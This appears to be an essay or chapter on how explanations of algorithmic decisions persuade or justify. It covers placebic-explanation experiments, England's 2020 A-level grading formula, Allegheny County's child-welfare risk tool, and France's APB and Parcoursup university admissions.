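Ye and Johnson (1995), in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, tested three types of explanation on 20 practising auditors, who evaluated the conclusions of a simulated expert system for auditing. Expert systems were programs that applied rules drawn from human experts. A trace lists the steps that led to a conclusion, a justification gives the grounds for those steps, and a strategy describes the overall plan. A trace might show that the system flagged the value of a company's unsold goods as doubtful because they had grown faster than sales. A justification would add that goods which don't sell tend to lose value. A strategy might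 be to look first at the accounts where an error would do the most damage.

The explanations made the system's advice more acceptable to the auditors, and justifications were the most effective at changing their attitudes. This suggests that professionals want to know why a conclusion follows as well as how a program reached it. But Ye and Johnson expected their results to apply to fields where, as in auditing, nobody can readily verify whether a decision is correct. In such fields, it may be hard to tell whether an explanation that changed an auditor's belief also improved it. None of the three explanations was empty, so the experiment could not separate the effect of good reasons from the effect of being given any reasons at all.

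An older experiment did include an empty reason. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) studied 120 people about to use a photocopier at a New York university. An experimenter asked to go first and gave no reason, a real one ("because I'm in a rush") or an empty one ("because I have to make copies"). The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large if the experimenter had more.

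| Share who agreed | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% | 93% | 94% |
| Large favour | 24% | 24% | 42% |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one when the favour was small, but did not help when it was large. The real reason seemed to help with large favours, although the difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard. Langer and colleagues inferred that people respond out of habit to the form of a request until granting it is a burden, and then begin to think about its content.

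Each group had only 15 to 25 people, and one of the two experimenters knew what the study was meant to show. The blog post *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024) points out that journals in applied fields still cite the study without much scepticism. It also describes a partial replication by Folkes, *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1985). In Folkes's first study, of 82 people, compliance was lower when the reason was within the asker's control, which suggests that people were listening to what the asker said.

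Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested the same idea with software in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*. They asked 30 people with a background in IT to use an app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. The app still recommended salad for lunch. Ten people saw no explanations, and ten saw empty ones, such as that the app needed the mother's details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". The other ten saw explanations that mentioned calories, nutritional values and how certain the system was.

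| Out of ten people | No explanation | Empty explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Felt they understood how it processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |

The empty explanations persuaded as many people to choose the salad as the real ones, and more people felt they understood the algorithm after reading them. The app had no algorithm. Eiband and colleagues had made up its recommendations for the study, along with the certainty figure that led some people to choose the salad.

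The study is too small to prove much. If empty explanations had no effect, and four of the 20 people in the first two groups would have chosen salad anyway, chance would put all four in the same group about 9 per cent of the time. Bad explanations also don't persuade everyone. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Some participants saw bogus explanations, designed to sound plausible without reflecting how the AI worked. Participants tended to go with their own intuitions, and fewer of those who saw bogus explanations followed the AI.

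Herbert's decision is more like a large favour than a small one, because he must answer for it and April has a lot to lose. If people think harder when more is at stake, he may notice when an explanation gives no real reason. But managers who handle hundreds of applications could easily come to treat each one as a small matter.

### Help or persuasion?

Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues write in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* that earlier research had suggested explanations might help people notice inaccurate advice. To test this, an experimenter has to look separately at cases where the advice is right and cases where it is wrong. Suppose a system gives advice on 100 yes-or-no decisions and is right about 80 of them.

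| | Right advice followed (of 80) | Wrong advice rejected (of 20) | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 56 | 6 | 62 |
| Explanation that persuades | 72 | 2 | 74 |
| Explanation that helps people judge | 72 | 12 | 84 |

In this invented example, the merely persuasive explanation increases the number of correct decisions because most of the advice is good. A company that counted only correct decisions would be pleased, even though its employees would now catch two of the system's mistakes instead of six, and catching mistakes is a large part of their job.

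In experiments, people have trouble with both kinds of case. Buijsman reports a 2023 study by Schemmer and colleagues of people trying to identify deceptive hotel reviews. Unaided participants were right 55.5 per cent of the time. Those who could revise their answers after seeing the output of a system with 86 per cent accuracy did no better, at 53.9 per cent, because they kept their first answer in 72 per cent of disagreements with the system.

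In a 2022 study by Dell'Acqua, which Buijsman also describes, 181 recruiters like Herbert evaluated 44 candidates with the help of AI. Those whose system was 85 per cent accurate did worse overall than those whose system was 75 per cent accurate, and they spent less time on the task and clicked less. Experienced recruiters did better than others with the weaker system and worse with the stronger one. They were generally more likely to think independently, which helps when the advice is poor but leads to worse decisions when it is good.

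Although neither result is directly about explanations, together they show that a useful explanation would have had to give the hotel participants a reason to give up their own answers and the recruiters a reason to keep checking. An explanation that only increased trust might have helped the hotel participants but harmed the recruiters.

*Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* proposes judging explanations by the information they add to a decision. An explanation might add information directly by giving the probability that a prediction is correct. Most methods instead produce something like a list of important features, which helps only if it enables people to get more information from the case in front of them. Such a list would help Herbert if it drew his attention to how quickly people like April leave and he could then check the company's records, but not if it merely looked scientific,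 even if he liked it.

### What Herbert's agreement is worth

A user's acceptance of an explanation is evidence that the reasons are good only to the extent that the user would have rejected bad ones. The photocopier experiment gives a rough idea of how much this matters. For small favours, 94 per cent of people agreed when given the real reason and 93 per cent when given an empty one, so agreement was almost no evidence of which reason a person had heard. For large favours, 42 per cent agreed when given the real reason and 24 per cent when given the empty one. If both reasons were equally common, about 64 per cent of those who agreed would have heard the real one, so agreement would be only weak evidence that the reason was real.

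Professionals may well do better in their own field, especially if they can check the facts and are free to disagree. If experienced recruiters regularly rejected a system's faulty explanations and accepted its sound ones, their acceptance would be useful evidence, but only that the explanations met the recruiters' standard. The Herbert who values rich relatives could accept an explanation because it appealed to a standard by which neither April nor her rivals should be judged.

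April is also owed her own answer. Kolarova and Schmude (2025) observe in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* that people in her position ask why an outcome is right as well as how it came about. Herbert's satisfaction with the software does not explain to her why the outcome is right.

Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023), in *The Case Against Explainability*, are more pessimistic about explanations for people like April. They identify four purposes of giving reasons in law: improving decisions, supporting due process, respecting the people involved as autonomous agents and strengthening the decision-maker's authority. They argue that explanations of an AI system's output serve only the last of these well, which creates a risk of manipulation. Much of the value of giving reasons comes from people's tendency to decide more carefully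 when they know they must defend the decision later, a tendency that machines don't have.

If the company made Herbert record his own ranking before he saw the software's, and then explain to April in writing why he had changed his mind, he would have to find a reason he was prepared to defend to her. "The system ranked you lower" would not be enough, and he would probably hesitate to mention her mother's connections.

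## School grades in England in 2020: a published standard that the public rejected

In 2020 the government cancelled England's summer exams because of the pandemic. These included A levels, which most candidates take at 18 and which universities use to choose their students. Ofqual, the exams regulator for England, replaced the exams with a statistical formula, and in August it had to defend 718,276 grades in a single morning. The formula did not use machine learning. People chose every step and wrote it down, and anyone with the data could have repeated the calculations, so the anger that followed was not caused by a system too opaque to check.

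The Education Secretary, Gavin Williamson, set the main constraint on 31 March, when he directed Ofqual to maintain standards as far as possible and to give grades "a similar profile to that in previous years". Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), a technical report of more than 300 pages, sets out five aims. The first was to give pupils the grades they would most likely have got in the exams. Ofqual also wanted to treat as many pupils as possible in the same way, to avoid systematically disadvantaging any group, to use a method that exam boards could carry out in time, and to make that method easy to explain. After consulting the public, Ofqual made clear that ease of explanation mattered less than the other four aims.

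For each subject, schools submitted the grade each pupil would probably have achieved and a ranking of the pupils. Past research suggested that teachers predict too high a grade about a third of the time and too low a grade about a sixth of the time, but are much better at ranking pupils. Ofqual therefore relied on the rankings and, in most cases, set the predicted grades aside. Using the predicted grades would have raised the share of A* grades (the highest) from 7.7 per cent in 2019 to 13.9 per cent. Ofqual did not accuse anyone of cheating. Almost all the teachers it interviewed said they had generally predicted how pupils would do on a good day, so their predictions would have been too high for pupils who had a bad one.

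In the consultation, 89 per cent of respondents supported the aims, but only 54 per cent supported putting more weight on statistics than on teachers' grades. None of them could yet see how the formula would affect a particular school.

### One class of twelve

For each grade, the formula predicted what share of a class would reach that grade or a better one:

P = c + r × (q − p)

- c is the share of the school's earlier pupils in the subject who reached the grade.
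- q is the share of this year's class who would reach it if they did as well as pupils across the country with similar results at GCSE, the exams that pupils take at 16.
- p is the same prediction for the school's earlier pupils.
- r is the share of pupils whose GCSE results the exam boards could find, taking the lower of the figures for this year and for past years.

The exam boards then gave out the predicted grades in the order of the teachers' ranking.

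Suppose Amina is the best of 12 pupils taking physics at her school. None of the 36 pupils who took it there over the previous three years got an A*. If this year's class had the same GCSE results as the earlier ones, q would equal p and the class would get a third as many of each grade as the earlier pupils did, with one A as the highest grade.

But Amina's GCSE results are in the top tenth nationally, while those of her classmates and all the earlier pupils were in the fifth tenth. In an example table from Ofqual, 36.1 per cent of pupils in the top tenth got an A*, compared with 0.5 per cent in the fifth. For an A*, q is therefore (36.1 + 11 × 0.5) ÷ 12, or about 3.5 per cent, and p is 0.5 per cent. If the boards found everyone's GCSE results, r is 1 and P is 0 + 3.0, or 3 per cent. Three per cent of 12 pupils is about a third of a pupil, which rounds down to zero A*s.

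| Grade | Earlier pupils (36) | Class if GCSE results had not changed | Class with Amina |
|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 12 | 4 | 3 |
| D | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| E | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Amina gets an A. Her strong GCSE results earn the class a second A, but it goes to the pupil ranked below her. Amina would have got an A* if just one of the three past pupils with As had got an A* instead, in an exam taken up to three years before. The prediction would then have been 5.7 per cent, or about 0.7 of a pupil, which rounds up to one.

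Finally, Ofqual moved the grade boundaries in each subject to bring national results into line with a national prediction. Amina would have been close to the A* boundary, so this step might have given her an A*, but it was not based on her work either.

Ofqual made an exception for small classes, because no formula can reliably predict the results of three or four people. It measured size by the harmonic mean of the number of pupils this year and the number in the past data, a kind of average that stays close to the smaller figure:

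H = 2 ÷ (1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

For Amina's class this is 2 ÷ (1/12 + 1/36), or 18. The boards used only the formula above 15, only the teachers' grades below 5, and a blend of the two in between. In a school where class sizes had stayed the same, teachers' grades therefore stood in classes of three or fewer and did not count in classes of ten or more.

Ofqual knew that this would favour small classes, since teachers tend to grade generously. It could have kept national results level by lowering everyone else's grades, but it decided not to because pupils in larger classes would then have done worse than the statistics predicted. That is a respectable reason, but pupils in small classes still had an advantage.

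### Results day

The formula set 39.1 per cent of A-level grades below teachers' predictions, nearly always by one grade, and about 2 per cent above them. Most candidates take three A levels, so the share of pupils who had at least one grade lowered was probably higher. National results still rose because of the small classes and other decisions in pupils' favour. Ofqual published the share of grades at A or A* for each type of school.

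| Type of school | 2019 | 2020 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent (fee-paying) | 43.9% | 48.6% | +4.7 |
| Comprehensive | 19.8% | 21.8% | +2.0 |
| Academy | 23.6% | 25.3% | +1.7 |
| Selective state school | 36.0% | 37.2% | +1.2 |
| Sixth-form and further education college | 20.5% | 20.8% | +0.3 |

Ofqual said that such changes vary between types of school in any year, but the year before, no type had moved by more than 1.9 points. The small-class rule is the most likely cause, since fee-paying schools tend to have smaller classes and teach more of the subjects that few pupils take. Top grades rose by 10.4 points in classical subjects and by 0.2 in sociology. Among pupils who took both maths and further maths, the share who got a higher grade in further maths, the harder subject, rose from 0.2 to 3.1 per cent.

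Pupils got their results on Thursday 13 August, and protests began at once. AOL's *Statistical models used to award exam results to be reviewed* (2020) reports that the government gave way on the Monday, saying pupils could have grades based on their teachers' estimates. FE News' *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) records that pupils kept the calculated grade if it was higher. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had used similar methods and also had to reissue their grades.

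### Reasons that people can reject

Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, treats this episode as a success for explanation because the government stated its aim, the public understood it well enough to reject it, and the government withdrew the policy. She distinguishes five things that a government could justify about such a system.

| What a government can justify | The question in 2020 |
|---|---|
| The decision in one case | Why did Amina get an A? |
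| The rule | Why does her school's past count? |
| The goal | Why keep national results near past levels? |
| How designers pursued the goal, and how well | Why this formula, and how accurate is it? |
| The effects on society | Why did fee-paying schools gain most? |

Most explanation methods deal with the first two. Pamuk wants officials to concentrate on the other three, because they involve political choices and because a citizen can judge a goal and its effects without following the calculation. Officials may appeal to their own party's values. They don't have to convince everyone, since in her view debate and possible sanctions will determine whether the public accepts their reasons.

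Pamuk objects to counterfactual explanations because they give power to whoever chooses them. A child protection agency might tell a mother that its system would have rated her child as safer if she had stopped drinking or moved house. The mother then knows what to do, but she has to take the advice on trust, and whoever chose that counterfactual has gained influence over her private life. If she complies, she confirms the system's predictions, which makes the system harder to reform. Pamuk thinks that good pupils at state schools, if given counterfactuals in 2020, would have been told to work even harder for a higher ranking, which would have added to the burdens of the people the formula treated worst.

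This is a good objection to counterfactuals that offer advice, but a weaker one to those that support a complaint, which Huang and Grote treat as a separate use. Amina cannot act on the fact that she would have got an A* if an earlier pupil at her school had got one. But this explanation is one sentence long, needs no expert, and shows anyone who hears it what the standard does.

Pamuk thinks technical transparency gives people too much technical detail and too little information about whether a system uses the right factors. Most people can't follow a list of variables and weights, so somebody must interpret it, and governments often hire those interpreters from the companies that built the system. In 2020, such a list would have shown that class size was a factor in grades without explaining whether it should have been.

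The 2020 grades fit her argument less well. Ofqual published its formula, its aims and its figures on types of school in the same technical report, so the public got the technical detail and the justification together. Research Live's *Statistics regulator to review exam results models* (2020) quotes Sharon Witherspoon, a vice-president of the Royal Statistical Society, blaming a lack of transparency for thousands of students' distress. Witherspoon's complaint has some basis. Ofqual's *Letter to heads of centre summer 2020 results* (2020) told schools that the regulator had issued a film and a factsheet but would hold back the precise details until results day, because some schools might otherwise work out their results early. People could therefore reject the full standard only after they had their grades, when universities were already making decisions.

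It is also unclear how far the stated reasons caused the revolt. A pupil who needed a B and got a D could be angry without having read a policy document. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021), the official review of all four countries' methods, reports that a key cause was the perception that the methods had disadvantaged poorer pupils. Yet the regulators' analyses found that gaps between groups of pupils had not widened. The public's verdict may therefore have been based partly on a mistake, although the figures for fee-paying schools gave people reason for suspicion. The reviewers also found that regulators had tested public reaction mainly to the process rather than to its effects on individuals, and that few people had checked individual results before release.

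Pamuk's claim is more convincing as an explanation of what the protesters could ask for. If the government had said only that a model had produced the grades, families could have appealed against their own children's results. Because the government had said it was keeping national results near past levels, people could demand that it give up that goal, and it did.

### Answering to a norm or to a person

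Ofqual had done more or less what the minister told it to do. Whether that is a defence depends on the kind of accountability involved. Waldron (2014) distinguishes two kinds in *Accountability*. In forensic accountability, a tribunal or similar body assesses a person's conduct against an established norm. The standard case is a court trying a corrupt official. In agent accountability, a person who acts for someone else, the principal, owes them an account of the work, and the principal decides what counts as doing it well. Waldron's example is an estate agent, whose client may dismiss him even if he has broken no rule.

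The estate agent must also explain clearly what he has been doing, and can't leave his client to find out. Waldron thinks rulers owe citizens the same effort, so if the public doesn't understand what its government is doing, the fault may be the government's rather than the public's. A 300-page technical report published on the day of the results is a poor way to meet this duty. Waldron also holds that an agent owes an account even when nobody is thinking of punishing him, whereas Bovens requires that the agent could face consequences.

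The formula does well by the first kind of accountability. Pamuk says that it broke no law, because the Education Secretary had authorised it, it followed fixed rules, and it did not discriminate on any legally protected ground. She uses this against the philosopher Seth Lazar, who thinks the legitimacy of power depends on proper procedure and authority. As she reads him, he would have to approve of the grades. The public instead condemned them by a political standard, because the education system had once again favoured private schools.

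Lazar treats proper procedure and authority as necessary for new forms of power to be permissible, so he can still say that a lawful and authorised formula was a bad one. He also requires publicity, meaning that reasonably competent members of a community must be able to work out whether the power over them is legitimate. A method that Ofqual kept partly secret until it took effect arguably fails that test. Lazar and Pamuk still disagree about who must act, because Pamuk's kind of accountability needs people who notice and object, whereas a system can fail Lazar's test even if nobody complains.

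Under agent accountability, it was not enough for Ofqual to obey the minister. Waldron observes that if principals could judge their agents only by the instructions they had given, agent accountability would become close to forensic accountability. The public had never told Ofqual that fee-paying schools must not gain most, but it was still entitled to object when they did.

But Ofqual had more than one principal, since it answered to ministers, who answered to voters. Pamuk records that the head of Ofqual and the most senior civil servant at the Department for Education resigned. Williamson, who had issued the direction, stayed in office until September 2021. The Office for Statistics Regulation later recommended that governments make clear in advance which responsibilities belong to the person who commissions a model and which belong to its developers. Otherwise, the people who wrote the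 formula may be blamed for a goal that somebody else chose.

### Would better publicity have justified the grades?

In 2021 Michele Loi, Andrea Ferrario and Eleonora Viganò proposed a form of transparency called design publicity. An organisation would publish the goals of its system, how the designers built those goals into it, how well the system achieves them, and the evidence for that measurement. They concluded that if the goals are justifiable, the system achieves them to a justifiable degree and the organisation applies the system consistently, then every decision the system produces is justified, even one that rests on a wrong prediction.

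Ofqual came close to meeting these conditions. It tried the formula on the 2019 candidates, whose real grades it knew. In 51 of 55 A-level subjects, the formula put more than 90 per cent of pupils within one grade of their real result. Ofqual considered this accuracy broadly comparable with that of ordinary exams, where two examiners can give the same work different grades. For the test, Ofqual left out schools with fewer than ten candidates in a subject and assumed that teachers would rank their pupils correctly.

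If the comparison is right, and Loi and his colleagues are right too, Amina has no complaint. She could reply that "within one grade" isn't good enough, because she may lose a university place over a single grade. She could also object, like the refused loan applicant, that the judgement was based on what other people had done, and this would be true however accurate the grades became. When an examiner marks too harshly, the mistake is about something the pupil wrote, and she can ask another examiner to look at it. In 2020 Amina had written no exam paper to be marked again.

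Ofqual's treatment of improving schools raises the same problem. Ofqual gave these schools no credit for their progress because progress seldom lasts. When it looked at GCSE results in 2015 and 2016, only 0.8 per cent of schools had beaten the average national change in both years. Ignoring progress is therefore sensible when forecasting results for schools in general. But a pupil at one of the few schools that really were improving was given a grade based on the school's worse years, and the formula's accuracy at other schools did not justify her grade. Design publicity would have let her know all this and helped her make her case, but it could not have settled whether the goal or the margin of error was justifiable.

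### An open system in Pennsylvania

Publishing a great deal can also lead to no public decision. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses a predictive model, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, when someone reports possible child abuse or neglect. The tool combines records from health, welfare, court, jail and other services into a risk score. A staff member then considers the score and decides whether to send an investigator.

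The county has been unusually open about the tool. Pamuk notes that it published its methods and much of its data, commissioned two outside evaluations and an ethics study, and let a researcher watch its staff at work. Experts used this material and reached different conclusions. The designers reported that the tool had reduced racial bias, and a commissioned evaluation found no significant bias. Other researchers found racial disparities in the scores, and found that staff had reduced these disparities only because they mistrusted the tool. Another critic argued that it discriminates against poor families. In Pamuk's view, county officials never defended their goals and trade-offs in a forum that could reach the families most affected, so the dispute has stayed among academics.

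Pamuk blames the kind of explanation the county gave, and she may be partly right. But the two cases differ in other ways. Families all over England received the grades on the same morning, and many were confident, well connected and free to say publicly what had happened to them. Parents suspected of neglect are fewer and often poor, hear their news one household at a time, and have good reason to keep quiet about it. They might not have protested even if the county had stated its goals clearly. Pamuk accepts that her approach depends on an engaged public and on effective ways to sanction officials.

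### What protects a minority?

This dependence matters because Pamuk wants the standards to be settled through politics. She compares a new algorithm to a new budget rule or a change in welfare benefits, and thinks citizens should decide whether the resulting gains and losses are fair. A majority could decide that a system's burdens are fair because they fall on other people.

One of Pamuk's examples shows the difficulty. In March 2025 the US State Department announced that it would use an AI tool to search foreign students' social media accounts for support for Hamas or other designated terrorist groups, and revoke the visas of those it identified. The press reported 1,400 revocations in the first month and a half. Pamuk would want the government to explain how it defined terms such as "terrorist" and "antisemitic", how the tool affected different nationalities, and how it weighed wrongly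 revoking a visa against missing a sympathiser. Suppose it did all this and most voters approved. The government would have answered to its principals, but these would not include the students, who cannot vote.

A court that applies fixed norms, such as due process or freedom of speech, whatever the majority thinks, could protect them. Waldron classes this kind of judicial review as forensic accountability. Pamuk's view allows for it, since she says that political accountability should supplement legal challenges to violations of rights. But this means that some standards must stay out of reach of the political process, and she doesn't say which ones. Public reason was meant to identify them, but she rejects it because it leaves citizens passive.

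The reversal in England also left some people worse off. Because pupils kept the higher of their two grades, at least 37.7 per cent of A-level grades were A or A*, up from 25.2 per cent in 2019. Ofqual had warned that generous grades would be unfair to the previous year's candidates, who might be competing for the same university places and jobs, and that pupils with strict teachers would lose out to pupils with lenient ones. A pupil whose teacher had predicted her grade for an average day rather than a good one had little chance of being heard, because the protesters had just won the standard that disadvantaged her.

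## University places in France: legal reasons and the applicants' idea of merit

The English government gave up its grading formula within days. France replaced its system for allocating university places in 2018, and in October 2026 its government announced that it would do so again. Applicants called both the old system and its 2018 replacement unfair, although the two used very different selection methods.

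French universities traditionally admitted anyone who had passed the baccalauréat, the exam at the end of secondary school. Only institutions such as the grandes écoles, which recruit through competitive exams, selected their students. By 2017 courses in popular subjects such as law, psychology and sport had far more applicants than places, but universities still could not legally choose the better students.

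A national platform called Admission Post-Bac (APB) had handled applications since 2009. Applicants listed up to 24 courses in order of preference. According to *Preference Reasoning in Matching Procedures* (2017), if a university course was oversubscribed, APB first gave priority to local applicants and then considered how high each applicant had placed the course on their list. Family circumstances also counted. APB broke any remaining ties by drawing lots. *Quotas for scholarship recipients* (2025) reports that this happened for 92 courses in 2017. In December 2017, France's highest administrative court found that the lotteries had no legal basis.

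A lottery is very easy to explain, but applicants who lost still thought it unjust that strong students had no better chance than weak ones. Socinfo's *Le parcoursup du combattant* (2024) attributes APB's downfall to the lotteries and to the ministry's refusal to be open about the platform's code. It considers the underlying matching method sound.

The new platform, Parcoursup, abolished the lotteries. A committee of teachers for each course now ranks applicants by how well their records and plans suit the course. According to *Mission flash sur Parcoursup*, a report for the French National Assembly (Courbon and Gumbs, 2026), this brought selection closer to merit, but the main complaints did not change much.

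### How Parcoursup assigns places

Parcoursup applicants can make up to ten choices, some of which cover the same course at several institutions, and they don't rank them at the start. Under APB, applicants who put a popular course second could lose priority to people who had put it first, so they had a reason to hide their real preferences. Parcoursup removes that reason because the teachers on each committee don't know where else they have applied.

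The platform then adjusts each committee's ranking to meet quotas for pupils on means-tested scholarships and, at ordinary university courses, for local residents. The result is the "call order". The Ministère de l'Enseignement supérieur's *Document de présentation des algorithmes de Parcoursup* (2021) describes how the platform each day offers free places, including any that applicants have given up, to the next people in the call order. An applicant can hold only one offer at a time, but she can stay on the waiting lists of courses she prefers. Since 2025 applicants have also had to rank the courses they are still waiting for, which speeds up the process but doesn't affect their place in any call order.

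Selective courses can refuse applicants they consider too weak, but an ordinary university course must rank everyone and can turn people away only because it is full. The law course at Paris 1 Panthéon-Sorbonne, for example, had to rank more than 19,000 applicants for 745 places and made offers to 2,063 of them.

An allocation of places is stable if no applicant and course would both prefer each other to what they have. In 1962 the mathematicians David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published a method for finding stable allocations, and APB used a version of it. Tajouri and colleagues write that Parcoursup uses it too. The ministry's description differs slightly, because the platform starts without the applicants' preferences. But if applicants always hold out for the courses they like best, their replies carry out much the same steps over several weeks.

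### Three applicants and two places

Suppose psychology and law have one place each. Alice, Bruno and Chloé apply for both, and all three prefer psychology. Their average grades are 17, 15 and 14 out of 20, and both courses rank applicants by grades alone.

Both courses offer their place to Alice, who takes psychology and turns down law. The law course then offers its place to Bruno, who accepts it and stays on the waiting list for psychology. Chloé gets no place. The result is stable because, although Bruno and Chloé would both like a better result, neither course ranks either of them above the student it already has.

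The university can show Chloé that everyone it admitted ranked above her. This fully answers her if she suspects that someone mixed up the files or that a professor's nephew got in with worse grades, but not if she thinks the courses should have considered her two internships. The table shows what would happen under two other rules. One ranks the applicants by work experience, which puts Chloé first and Alice last. The other uses grades with a scholarship quota, assuming that only Chloé has a scholarship.

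| Rule | Psychology | Law | No place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grades | Alice | Bruno | Chloé |
| Work experience | Chloé | Bruno | Alice |
| Grades with a scholarship quota | Chloé | Alice | Bruno |

If the courses ranked applicants by work experience, the university could give Alice the same proof it gave Chloé, and she would probably find it just as unsatisfactory. The proof works for any ranking, so it can't show that a ranking is good.

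The quota creates a different problem because the ministry's method rounds up the required number of scholarship holders. When there is only one place, even a small quota puts Chloé at the top of the call order, so Bruno loses the place to her even though the teachers ranked him higher. The university can still tell him that everyone admitted was above him in the call order, but to justify rejecting him it would have to defend the quota's aim of widening access to higher education.

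Stability also depends on applicants' patience. Suppose that under the first rule Bruno tires of waiting and gives up his claim to psychology, and Alice then decides to study abroad. Psychology goes to Chloé, although Bruno ranked above her and preferred it to law. Courbon and Gumbs report that disadvantaged pupils tend to give up their original ambitions for a shorter wait. The platform may therefore follow its rules at every step and still favour people who are able to wait.

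### What a rejected applicant can find out

French law goes further than the GDPR by using the word "justify". A rejected applicant has a month to ask the institution for the criteria and methods it applied to her and for "the pedagogical reasons that justify the decision". But under the 2018 law that created Parcoursup, nobody else could obtain this information, because legislators wanted to keep the teachers' deliberations secret.

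UNEF, a students' union, challenged the restriction before the Conseil constitutionnel, which reviews whether French laws respect the constitution. The union relied on the 1789 Declaration of the Rights of Man, which gives society "the right to ask a public official for an accounting of his administration". The Conseil constitutionnel's *Decision no. 2020-834 QPC of 3 April 2020* (2020) upheld the law on condition that, after each year's admissions, every institution publishes the criteria it used and the extent to which it relied on algorithms. The judges accepted that some secrecy protects the teachers' independence. They noted that a decision may not rest on an algorithm alone, since the committee and then the head of the institution must assess each application on its merits.

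Both sides claimed victory. UNEF's *Parcoursup* (2020) announced the end of opacity, while the Ministère de l'Enseignement supérieur's *Parcoursup* (2020) announced that the platform was constitutional. Both claims had some basis. Courses now publish more than 11,000 reports a year, according to a ministerial answer in the records of the Assemblée nationale, but they can still keep their ranking algorithms secret.

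Each course also publishes the weights of its criteria before anyone applies. A course might give 60 per cent to academic results, 4 per cent to personal qualities and 2 per cent to outside activities. Applicants can therefore know the official standard in advance, unlike pupils in England in 2020, but they can't tell whether the committee follows it. Courbon and Gumbs learned of a rejected applicant whose course had called motivation "essential" and given it a weight of 15 per cent. When he asked why he had been rejected, the course seemed to mention only his grades.

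A difference of this size can decide who gets in. Suppose grades make up the other 85 per cent, and the teachers give Chloé 18 out of 20 for motivation and Bruno 10. Chloé's total is 0.85 × 14 + 0.15 × 18 = 14.6, and Bruno's is 0.85 × 15 + 0.15 × 10 = 14.25. Chloé ranks first under the published weights, but Bruno would rank first if the committee looked only at grades.

Committees receive so many applications that they have an obvious reason to sort them by numbers alone. In 2018 a school in Bordeaux received 2,935 applications for 96 places on its preparatory science courses. Spending ten minutes on each would have taken 489 hours. The ministry offers committees a tool that ranks applicants by their grades, and teachers are supposed to supplement it with their own judgement. Courbon and Gumbs fear that some committees use only numbers for the first round of sorting, and they want courses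 to publish the algorithms used in that round. Without those algorithms, an applicant cannot tell whether the reasons in her letter are the ones that counted.

### Four ways to explain or justify a refusal

Tajouri and colleagues use French admissions to test a general theory of explanation and justification. They take part of it from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that people can settle what to do by exchanging arguments and looking impartially for the best one. The rest comes from Chaïm Perelman, a legal theorist who studied how arguments win an audience's assent. In Perelman's view, no argument compels agreement by itself, and its success depends on the context and on what the audience needs and expects.

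The theory has four models, each of which can serve as an explanation or as a justification.

| Model | As an explanation | As a justification |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Describes correctly how the system worked | Shows that the system meets scientific standards |
| Norm-oriented | Reports the norms that designers built in | Argues that the system complies with a legal or moral norm |
| Expressive | Reports the motives and values behind the designers' choices | Appeals to motives and values that the recipient shares |
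| Communicative | Uses discussion to help the recipient understand | Uses discussion to establish that the decision is legitimate |

Tajouri and colleagues find that all four fail with rejected applicants. The ministry argues on technical grounds that Parcoursup has a better algorithm than APB, and it offers users technical help. Applicants mostly wanted advice, such as whether a particular course was worth including among their choices. An account of the algorithm didn't answer their questions, so it hardly worked as an explanation, let alone a justification.

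The norm-oriented justification for Parcoursup is that it complies with the 2018 law and the GDPR. Few rejected applicants deny this. They object that a good student deserves to study the subject she wants at the university she wants, and the system's legality has no bearing on that. Tajouri and colleagues think the system's defenders confuse the norms that shaped it with norms the applicants would accept.

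The expressive model fails because the ministry and families value different things. The ministry is proud of matching applicants to places efficiently, whereas families complain that the process is inhuman. Some parents said that everyone was hiding behind the algorithm.

Applicants also wanted to speak to the people who run the courses, to find out why they had been rejected and to argue their case, but they seldom got the chance. A department can receive 500 to 1,000 requests in a short period, and universities respond with standard letters that their legal and academic staff have prepared in advance.

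Sometimes the stated reason also conceals the real one. The director of a law course on Monmaster, the separate platform for Master's courses, said that selection was really based on grades, which the rules reportedly forbade. The platform recorded that rejected applicants had reached a "satisfactory level" and successful ones an "excellent level". One student who wanted to become a notary was rejected despite a good record and internships in the profession, and she felt that nobody had taken her plans into account.

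### How strong is the evidence?

Instead of interviewing applicants, Tajouri and colleagues rely on surveys and on *Contester Parcoursup*, a 2024 book by Annabelle Allouch and Delphine Espagno-Abadie about people who contested their results. These people are probably angrier than most applicants, so the book is good evidence of what they object to but not of how many others agree with them.

Tajouri and colleagues report about 23,000 appeals a year to regional commissions, but these are mainly requests for help from people who have no offer at all, according to Courbon and Gumbs, who put the number of such requests at 22,235 in 2025. The commissions look for a course with free places and do not normally reconsider the refusal. Actual challenges are rare. The official mediator for education received fewer than 200 complaints about Parcoursup in 2024. But France's Defender of Rights told Courbon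 and Gumbs that users often don't know whom to complain to or on what grounds, so the low number doesn't show that people accept their results.

In 2019, 27 per cent of students surveyed called Parcoursup unfair. In a 2025 survey of secondary school pupils, 34 per cent called it fair and 53 per cent called it transparent. The two surveys asked different groups, so they don't show a trend. The 2025 figures mean that at least 19 per cent of the pupils called Parcoursup transparent without calling it fair. More information about the procedure would probably not have been enough to convince them that it was fair.

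### Does a justification need the applicant's assent?

Tajouri and colleagues judge a justification by whether it wins the recipient's reasoned assent. Suppose the university tells Chloé that a teacher read her application carefully and gave her motivation full weight, and she accepts the refusal. In fact, a spreadsheet sorted the applicants by grades and nobody opened her letter. The university got her assent by deceiving her.

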